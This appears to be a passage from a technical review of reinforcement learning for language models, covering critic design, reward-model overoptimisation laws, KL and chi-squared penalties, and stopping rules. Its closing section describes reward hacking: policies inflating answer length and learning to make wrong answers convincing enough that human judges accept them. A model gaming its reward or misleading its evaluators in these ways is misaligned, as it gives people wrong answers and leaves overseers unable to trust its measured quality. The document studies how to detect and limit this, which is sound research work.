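This gives a $\lambda$ of 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. At either length, the final score directly affects roughly the last 5% of the answer, whereas with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.95 it directly affects roughly the last 20 tokens. The opening still gets its credit almost entirely from the critic's predictions, since the final score's weight there is about two in a billion. Those predictions therefore need to be good. *VAPO* scored only 11 without pretraining the critic, and 45 with pretraining but a fixed $\lambda$.

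The full *VAPO* method, which trains a critic, scored 60 to 61 in three runs. DAPO, a critic-free refinement of GRPO, had scored 50. The critic may not account for the whole ten-point difference, because *VAPO* also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, and it scored 54 without that training.

### Predicting probabilities instead of a number

*Start Classifying* changes only the critic's last layer and its loss. An ordinary critic outputs one number and is trained with squared error. The paper's version, HL-Gauss PPO, divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins and outputs a probability for each. A target of 1 becomes a narrow bell curve covering two or three bins around 1, and the critic learns to match that curve. The value is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities, and PPO uses it as before.

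On five mathematics competitions, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 18.74% when trained with this critic, 15.88% with an ordinary critic, and 16.00% with DAPO. The ordinary critic was a strong baseline because it had pretraining and several other improvements from *VAPO*. The new critic also did better with a 4-billion-parameter model (17.18% against 15.33%) and on questions that required web searches (47.13% against 44.91%).

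The controls test whether the extra outputs explain the gain. Putting the whole target in a single bin lowered the average to 14.86%, although that critic had just as many outputs. A critic with only two bins, one for success and one for failure, scored 15.50%. Splitting the target between the two nearest bins gave 17.55%, so most of the benefit seems to come from targets that reflect which values are close together. The amount of smoothing also matters, since widening the bell curve by a third reduced the average to 17.00%, below the 17.55% from splitting the target. The paper gives one score per setting, so some of these differences may be luck.

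The imbalance between penalties and rewards described earlier developed during training. With the ordinary critic, the ratio of the average penalty to the average reward rose from 0.13 at step 30 to 2.6 at step 300. The new critic's ratio of about 1 isn't always correct, however. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and the critic is right on average, the ratio is $p/(1-p)$, which equals 1 only when $p$ is one half and should rise as the policy improves.

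The comparison with measured success rates is better evidence. The researchers estimated each partial answer's chance of success from 256 continuations. The new critic's Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 19% lower overall than the ordinary critic's. On partial answers that would probably fail, which the ordinary critic overrated, the new critic scored 0.121 and the ordinary critic 0.296.

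### A critic that reasons

Shan and colleagues replace the scalar critic with a language model that writes an assessment of the partial solution and then scores its chance of success from 0 to 10. Their method, GenAC, divides each answer into segments of about 120 tokens and asks the critic for a score at each boundary. The critic first learns the format from examples written by GPT-5. It then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward

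$$R_v=1-(r-\hat v)^2$$

where $r$ is the answer's final reward and $\hat v$ is the critic's score divided by 10. This favours honest probabilities. If the true chance of success is 0.3, a score of 3 earns 0.79 on average, while a score of 0 earns 0.70 and a score of 5 earns 0.75.

Before using this reasoning critic for training, the researchers compared it on a fixed policy with ordinary critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, training the ordinary critics with ten random seeds at each size. The ordinary critics' errors were similar at every size and varied sharply from seed to seed. The reasoning critics had lower errors at every size, improved with size, and varied less. They also picked the best of eight next segments 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic.

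The effect on the policy was smaller. GenAC's policy averaged 51.90% across six mathematics benchmarks, while three runs of VC-PPO averaged 50.85% and three runs of GRPO averaged 49.96%. GenAC's result comes from a single run, and the best VC-PPO run reached 51.23%, so GenAC's lead over VC-PPO could be partly chance.

### Limited networks or poor training

Shan and colleagues attribute these results to limits on what a critic can compute in one pass. A scalar critic performs a fixed number of sequential operations, no matter how hard the question is. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose value functions are as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth cannot represent these functions in one pass. Making the transformer larger doesn't help, but letting it write out intermediate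 steps does.

The theorem concerns specially constructed problems and does not show that ordinary mathematics questions are among them. It also does not rule out a good approximation, which is all a baseline needs. Moreover, a partial solution already contains much of the sequential work, because the policy has written down its reasoning.

*Start Classifying* argues instead that squared error is a valid way to learn an expected score, and that the problem is in optimisation and calibration. Its result supports this. Errors disappear when the critic's final layer and loss change, even though the critic still predicts in one pass, so a limit on one-pass networks can't explain those errors.

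The variation between seeds also suggests that the critic's error is limited mainly by training, not expressive power. If expressive power were the main limit, critics of the same size should all stop at about the same error. When some seeds reach a much lower error than others, the network can represent a better function than most runs find.

An optimisation problem doesn't explain why the reasoning critics kept improving with size, but they differ from scalar critics in more than their reasoning. They choose among 11 scores, as in classification, and their prompt contains information about the policy. Without that information, the error of the 8-billion-parameter reasoning critic rose from 0.051 to 0.058, compared with about 0.067 for an ordinary critic, so the information may account for nearly half the difference. A fair test would train one-pass categorical critics and reasoning critics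 on the same data at several sizes, and give both the same information. Until someone runs that test, the simple change to the loss is the better first fix.

### Critics that lag behind the policy

A critic learns from answers written by earlier versions of the policy, so its predictions always describe a slightly older policy. Like other critic errors, this can bias policy updates when $\lambda$ is below 1. If a method's success rate has recently risen from 30% to 70% but the critic still predicts 0.3, an update with $\lambda=0$ will favour an alternative that succeeds only 50% of the time.

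New methods are especially vulnerable to critic errors because they start out rare. If one rollout in a thousand uses a new method, a batch of 1,024 contains about one example. The critic's estimate then depends mostly on how closely that example resembles other text.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, measured a critic's uncertainty by giving it several output heads and training each on a different sample of the rollouts. The heads disagreed less as training went on, and less on training problems than on new ones. The researchers then gave the policy a bonus for reaching states where the heads disagreed. With 16 heads, this raised PPO's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.6%, close to plain GRPO's 48.2%. Agreement between heads doesn't guarantee accuracy, because they share most of their network and can all make the same mistake.

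One remedy for lag is to train the critic faster, so Yue and colleagues set its learning rate at twice the policy's. GenAC also includes the policy's size and recent average reward in the critic's prompt, for example that an 8-billion-parameter model succeeds 29% of the time. The average changes with every batch, so the critic can adjust before its own parameters have caught up.

Even a capable model needs a description of the policy, because value depends on the policy. Without any training as a critic, GPT-5 had a squared error of 0.164, and the description reduced it to 0.129. But an average can't show which methods have improved, so the critic still has to keep training on new rollouts.

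The reasoning critic's advantage was also larger on unfamiliar problems. Its error was 20% lower than the ordinary critic's on problems like those in training, and about 50% lower on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This could make it more useful as the policy moves away from its starting point.

### What favours each choice

Critic-free training is the more common choice for reasoning models. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with GRPO, which needs no critic, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* cites the critic's size as a reason to avoid one. Shan and colleagues say PPO-style methods have fallen out of favour. But some developers still use critics. Yuan and colleagues, at ByteDance, report applying VC-PPO to an internal model that scored 74% on AIME, and *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* lists several critic-based methods from 2026.

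Shan and colleagues estimated the computation each method needs for answers averaging 2,048 tokens.

| Method | Where it estimates value | Computation per training step (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | At the prompt | 0.6 |
| PPO or VC-PPO | At every token | 1.0 |
| GenAC | About every 120 tokens | 2.1 |
| VinePPO, four continuations | About every 120 tokens | 4.3 |

GenAC would need less compute with longer segments. Another way to get a learned baseline may also take less compute. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates the baseline from the policy's own internal states, which contain information about how well an answer is likely to do.

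A sampled baseline is the safer default when answers are short and rollouts take little compute. It needs no second network to pretrain or keep up to date, and it works well when the policy solves a fair share of the prompts but not nearly all. VinePPO is worth its extra compute on short solutions with clear steps, where a few continuations can be enough to identify the step that mattered.

A critic is more useful when each rollout takes a lot of time or compute, as when an agent works for an hour on one task. GRPO and RLOO need several attempts at the same task to form a baseline, while a critic can provide one for a single attempt. A critic also helps with long answers if the outcome is often settled well before the end. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, but halfway through an answer its chance of success is already either 90% or 10%. The mean squared advantage of the later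 tokens is 0.25 with the prompt's average as the baseline, but 0.09 with accurate predictions at the halfway point, so the gradient is much less noisy even at $\lambda=1$.

The benefit of a trained critic depends on how well it tracks changes in value within an answer. Before starting a long run, a developer can test this by taking a few hundred partial answers, sampling several next steps from each, and estimating the value of each step from about 32 continuations. If the critic picks the best step no more often than chance, GRPO or RLOO will probably do as well with less computation. If it does clearly better, the developer can pretrain it on final scores, start with $\lambda=1$ for both networks, and lower the policy's $\lambda$ only if that improves accuracy. The test is worth repeating during training, because a critic that ranked the original policy's steps correctly may misrank steps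 in methods the policy has learned since.

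## Deciding how far to optimise

With or without a critic, a policy that trains for long enough will usually keep raising its reward model's score, called the proxy reward. The quality that the score is meant to measure, called the true reward, tends to rise at first and then fall. Training past the true reward's peak is called overoptimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer therefore has to choose when to stop training, although the true reward is expensive to measure.

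### An experiment with a known true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a model in place of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained and treated its score as the true reward. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

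They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n, which leaves the policy's parameters alone and keeps the answer that the proxy scores highest out of $n$. Both methods move the distribution of answers away from the initial policy's, and for best-of-n the distance has a simple formula:

$$\text{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The gold score followed a smooth curve when plotted against $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. With the initial policy's average score set to zero, the fitted curves were

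$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the loss that eventually overtakes it. Each method has its own pair of coefficients.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from theory. The best-of-n formula is better tested, because they chose it after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$ and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

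Suppose that for some reward model $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. The best-of-n formula then gives the following scores.

| $n$ | KL (nats) | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, where the true score is $\alpha^2/4\beta=1$. Sixteen samples give 90% of the possible gain, and the next 131 add the rest. Beyond that, more samples make the chosen answer worse on average, even though its proxy score never goes down.

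Results for single prompts are less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the proxy scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55. The gold model is therefore an imperfect judge too, since it scored the pothole answer above the correct one, the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its data, but not how far those labels depart from what people want.

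### What moves the peak

Larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. The best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew.

A small fall in $\beta$ can matter a great deal. Setting the derivative of the reinforcement learning formula to zero puts the peak at

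$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

With $\alpha=1$, the peak comes at a KL of 7.4 nats when $\beta=0.5$ and 20 nats when $\beta=0.4$. Because a 20% reduction in one coefficient nearly triples the KL at which training should stop, a stopping point extrapolated from a fitted curve deserves little trust until the curve has visibly begun to flatten.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the loss on test pairs was 0.686, compared with $\log 2\approx0.693$ for guessing. Four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

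Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes and found that size had little effect on over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster.

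PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to go past it. Some changes to a policy, such as a new preference between two synonyms, add KL without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot. A KL limit found with best-of-n therefore doesn't carry over to PPO. The relationship between gold and proxy scores was much more similar across the two methods, although PPO's gold score peaked somewhat higher.

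### The KL penalty as a way of stopping early

Gao and colleagues found no sign that a KL penalty steers the policy towards better answers at a given KL distance from the reference model. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on that distance, although penalised runs had higher proxy scores at the same distance.

The penalty made a run settle at a certain distance instead of drifting further. If an unpenalised run passes through 10 nats at step 500 and a penalised run settles at 10 nats, the two policies should have about the same gold score. Choosing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ (not the $\beta$ in the fitted curves) is then a way of choosing when to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

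The penalty can still be useful despite this result, since a run has to stop somehow. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The initial policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and training with no penalty lowered it to 9.16. The comparison shows that unrestrained training can leave a policy worse than it started, but not that a penalty works better than saving the unpenalised policy at the right moment.

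### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects.

The regressional effect comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among answers with a proxy score of $s$, the average true quality is

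$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the error's variance is a third of the quality's, the fraction is three-quarters. Answers that score 2 have an average quality of 1.5, and answers that score 4 have an average quality of 3. On average, error makes up the remaining quarter of the score, however high the score is. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means higher average quality. Noise of this kind can slow the rise in true reward but can't reverse it. The gold score in the experiment did fall, so something other than this noise must have caused the fall.

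Gao and colleagues mainly suspect the extremal effect, in which a relationship that held in the training data breaks down outside it. Among ordinary answers of 50 to 300 words, the longer ones may be better. A reward model that learns this may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even at 2,000 words, where extra length only wastes the reader's time. On this reading, $\beta$ measures how badly the reward model extrapolates, and it falls with reward model size because larger models extrapolate better.

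The causal effect can occur even within the familiar range. For example, length predicts quality because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. This would look much like noise in the curves.

The adversarial effect occurs only when a policy actively manipulates its evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and cautioned that the laws might break down for models that could.

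### Errors with heavy tails

The noise formula assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when they are not. An error has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0$$

If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, there are provably policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. The true reward of these policies may be no better than the reference model's.

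For example, suppose one reward model overrates an answer by more than $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ (a heavy tail), and another does so with probability $e^{-x}$ (a light tail). A policy exploits each model by occasionally producing a hugely overrated answer and otherwise behaving normally. In every case below, this adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward.

| Size of the error | How often the policy produces it | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
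|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Over 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The policy needs about 10 nats of KL divergence to gain ten units of undeserved reward with the light tail, however it collects them, but with the heavy tail the divergence needed shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger and rarer. No penalty coefficient $\beta$ can fix this, because a heavy tail always contains errors large enough to defeat it, like the one in the earlier example of answers that cite invented trials.

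Kwa and colleagues proved that the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the errors and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and true quality has no upper bound.

Whether the reward model's error is independent of true quality matters as much as how heavy the error's tails are, as one of their examples shows. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right, but for mediocre answers, whose quality lies between −1 and 1, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet answers that score above 1 average 0.74 in quality, and those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because mediocre answers with large positive errors outnumber the good ones.

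The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave 16,000 texts from a chat model scores that were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for sequences of tokens that Starling overrated, but a policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They think the fall that Gao and colleagues observed came from dependence between error and quality, though they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails or that a stronger search would find heavy tails.

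Heavy tails are therefore a poor explanation for the overoptimisation seen so far. They are a more realistic worry for rewards such as trading profits, where extreme values are common. A reward with fixed limits can't have a heavy tail, but it can still be wrong, as in the invented-trial example, where every score lay between 0 and 1.

### A stronger penalty

Kwa and colleagues left open whether some other penalty could cope with heavy tails. The main candidate is the chi-squared divergence:

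$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right]$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself. If an answer becomes a million times as likely, its ratio is a million, but the logarithm is only about 14. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that produces an error of over 1,000 once in 100 answers has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, and the policy in the second row has one of about 100 million. The divergence therefore no longer shrinks as the policy exploits rarer errors. This protection holds as long as the error's variance is finite. With a tail of $x^{-1.5}$, whose variance is infinite, the divergence would again shrink to zero.

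Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that a KL penalty is too weak in general, not only for heavy tails. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. Adding a chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient lowers that limit to a factor of $1+1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

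In the invented-trial example with $\beta=0.01$, 98% of answers cited an invented trial under the KL penalty alone. The combined penalty reduces that share to 1%, with an average true quality of 0.89. A KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$ did equally well, so the benefit of the combined penalty is that setting the coefficient ten times too low does much less damage.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee for this kind of penalty. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference model's own answers, and measure each reward's improvement in its standard deviations there. Then

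$$\text{true improvement}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\text{proxy improvement}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The guarantee holds whatever the proxy's errors are outside the reference model's usual answers, but it weakens quickly as optimisation increases. For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is $n^2/(2n-1)-1$. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed and $r=0.8$. Best-of-4 raises the proxy by 1.03 standard deviations and is guaranteed to raise the true reward by at least 0.44. Best-of-16 raises the proxy by 1.77, but the guaranteed gain falls to 0.19. By best-of-32 the bound is negative, so the theorem no longer rules out a fall in the true reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score often kept rising well beyond that point, so a developer who stopped where the guarantee ends would usually stop too soon.

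The chi-squared and KL penalties have performed similarly when well tuned. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the chi-squared runs reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL. That difference is smaller than the 0.27 by which the KL runs varied from seed to seed.

The difference was larger in tasks with many steps, where small changes in behaviour can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy counted the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far out of the healthy range. Penalising differences in actions gave no improvement over the reference policy, while penalising differences in the states and actions that the policy actually reached cut the loss by about a third. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that answers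 once, but they may differ for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss removes the constant and leaves a loss on the policy itself:

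$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Overoptimisation occurs even when there is no separate reward model to exploit, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Under all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. With weak penalties, the best policy often appeared a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

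The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, and the largest model was the most robust. IPO overoptimised less than the other methods. It aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, whereas DPO always rewards a wider one. Correcting for summary length did not eliminate overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for either exact curve.

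A cause specific to these methods is that the loss depends only on the probabilities of answers in the data. Suppose there are three possible answers, equally likely under the reference model. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. The loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 achieve that, and so do 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The loss therefore does not prevent the policy from moving nearly all its probability to an answer that nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single labelled pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted probability to unseen sequences.

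Huang and colleagues turned their combined penalty into a one-line change to DPO, called χPO, and tested it on the same summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

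The methods perform about equally well at the usual setting, shown in the first row. χPO does much better when the penalty is too weak or training runs too long. At $\beta=0.05$, it still lost more than eight points between one pass and four, so it reduces the need for a stopping rule but doesn't remove it.

### Later measurements

The same rise and fall appears with newer kinds of evaluator, including Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still uses the 2022 laws as its main account of how the gap between proxy and true reward grows.

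The finding that policies of different sizes peak at the same KL may not hold generally. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested an objective that rewards varied output instead of closeness to a reference model. Models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without collapsing immediately, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at a similar KL. Training with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another, even within the same family.

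Gao and colleagues had not found a clear law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move $K$ nats, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

The reasoning treats optimisation as choosing the best of many answers whose qualities are independent and normally distributed. The $M$ comparisons contain information about at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. A KL budget also limits the number of answers to choose from, because picking the best of $n$ uses about $\log n$ nats. The lower of these two limits determines the gain.

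They tested the data half of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. This is clear evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence that the formula needs the square root. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

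Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful KL budget by $\log 10\approx2.3$ nats and the theoretical limit on the gain by only about a tenth. The law doesn't give the starting budget, which depends on how much comparisons on one prompt reveal about other prompts. It also describes an ideal use of the data, for which the true reward levels off instead of falling. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and nobody has yet tested the law with human labels or with a policy that is being trained.

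### Setting a stopping rule

No formula gives the right KL in advance, so deciding when to stop requires measuring quality directly during the run. The measurements should come from people, or from a judge that was not used in training and agrees with people on similar answers. The reward model's own score cannot show when to stop because it usually keeps rising after quality has peaked.

A best-of-n pilot helps the developer decide when to start checking a PPO run for over-optimisation. The developer samples a few hundred answers to each test prompt from the initial policy, and has people judge the answers that the reward model ranks first at $n=4$, 16, 64 and 256. If quality stops improving at $n=64$, the proxy score of those top-ranked answers is a useful warning level for PPO. The KL divergence at that point is not a useful warning level, because PPO needs much more KL to reach the same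 proxy score.

During the run, measurements should be evenly spaced in $d$, the square root of KL, rather than in KL itself. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so saving the policy at regular step intervals gives roughly this spacing. With DPO, several saved policies should come from the first half of the first pass through the data.

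Suppose 500 comparisons at each point give these win rates against the initial policy.

| $d$ | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 4 | 66% |
| 3 | 9 | 69% |
| 4 | 16 | 68% |
| 5 | 25 | 61% |

Each figure is uncertain by about four points either way. The run should stop after the fifth measurement because it is the second in a row without a new best. The results for the policies at 4, 9 and 16 nats are too close to rank. The policy at 4 nats is the sensible choice unless a direct comparison on fresh prompts shows that the one at 9 nats is clearly better. The comparison needs fresh prompts because the highest of several noisy results is partly due to luck.

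The earlier policy is preferable because of the shape of the curves. Under the best-of-n formula, stopping at half the ideal KL keeps 91% of the possible gain, and stopping at twice the ideal keeps 83%. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the figures are 95% and 92%. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses little of the gain, and an early policy is also less likely to have exploited the evaluator's mistakes that the test prompts don't reveal.

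A moderate KL penalty is still worth having because it limits how far the policy can drift between measurements. The developer should repeat the measurements whenever the reward model, the policy's size or the training algorithm changes. If quality peaks too early to be useful, the developer needs a better evaluator. This can come from more varied comparisons, a larger reward model or an ensemble of reward models. It can also come from retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers, which the 2022 formula predicts would raise the final score.

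## Recognising reward hacking in training and in released models

A fall in measured quality is a reason to stop a run, but it doesn't show what the policy has learned to exploit. Reward hacking often changes the answers, which grow longer, use set phrases more often, and become more alike for the same prompt. The proxy reward also often rises while scores from people or a gold standard stall. Each of these signs can also have a harmless cause, so developers need ways to tell the difference.

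### Answers that grow longer

Answer length is the easiest sign of reward hacking to plot. Reward models often favour long answers, and a policy can lengthen an answer more easily than it can improve it. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, an early study called *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that answers grew steadily longer during training and that length accounted for much of the apparent improvement.

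Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, ran a newer test. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2. In a second set of runs, they reduced each reward $R$ according to the answer's length $\ell$:

$$R'=\frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt. The researchers chose $\alpha=0.33$, which reduces a reward of 0.8 to 0.60 for an answer of average length. An answer twice as long would need an initial reward of almost 1.0 to end up with the same 0.60.

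| Policy | Training | Arena-Hard score (tokens) | AlpacaEval score (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary reward | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B | Length-adjusted reward | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary reward | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B | Length-adjusted reward | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

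Ordinary training at least doubled the length of the answers, and the length-adjusted runs scored as well or better without most of the extra words. The smaller model's Arena-Hard score rose by 19 points while its AlpacaEval score fell by six, which shows the risk of relying on one benchmark. Language models judge the answers in both benchmarks, so neither result directly measures what people would prefer.

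Answers can also grow longer without the policy exploiting its evaluator. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with an answer key, its solutions on the MATH500 test grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. The answer key gave no credit for length, so the extra tokens were inefficient reasoning. When a policy is trained on a reward model, people can check whether its answers improved beyond getting longer by comparing answers of similar length from early and late in the run. If they no longer prefer the later answers, the apparent improvement came mostly from length.

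### Answers that persuade without being more correct

Convincing wrong answers are harder to spot than long answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Training with a general reward model raised the share of wrong story answers that people accepted from 46.7% to 70.2%, although the model's accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

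The story result is weaker than it first appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the study's code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model's input left out the story entirely. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't identify it, training can teach the policy little except how to persuade. With the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the hacking disappeared.

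Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human tests. When they kept the newer model but truncated the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but the hacking did not return, so the missing text alone can't explain the hacking. Their results still suggest first checking, in any suspected case, whether both the policy and the evaluator had enough information to do the task.

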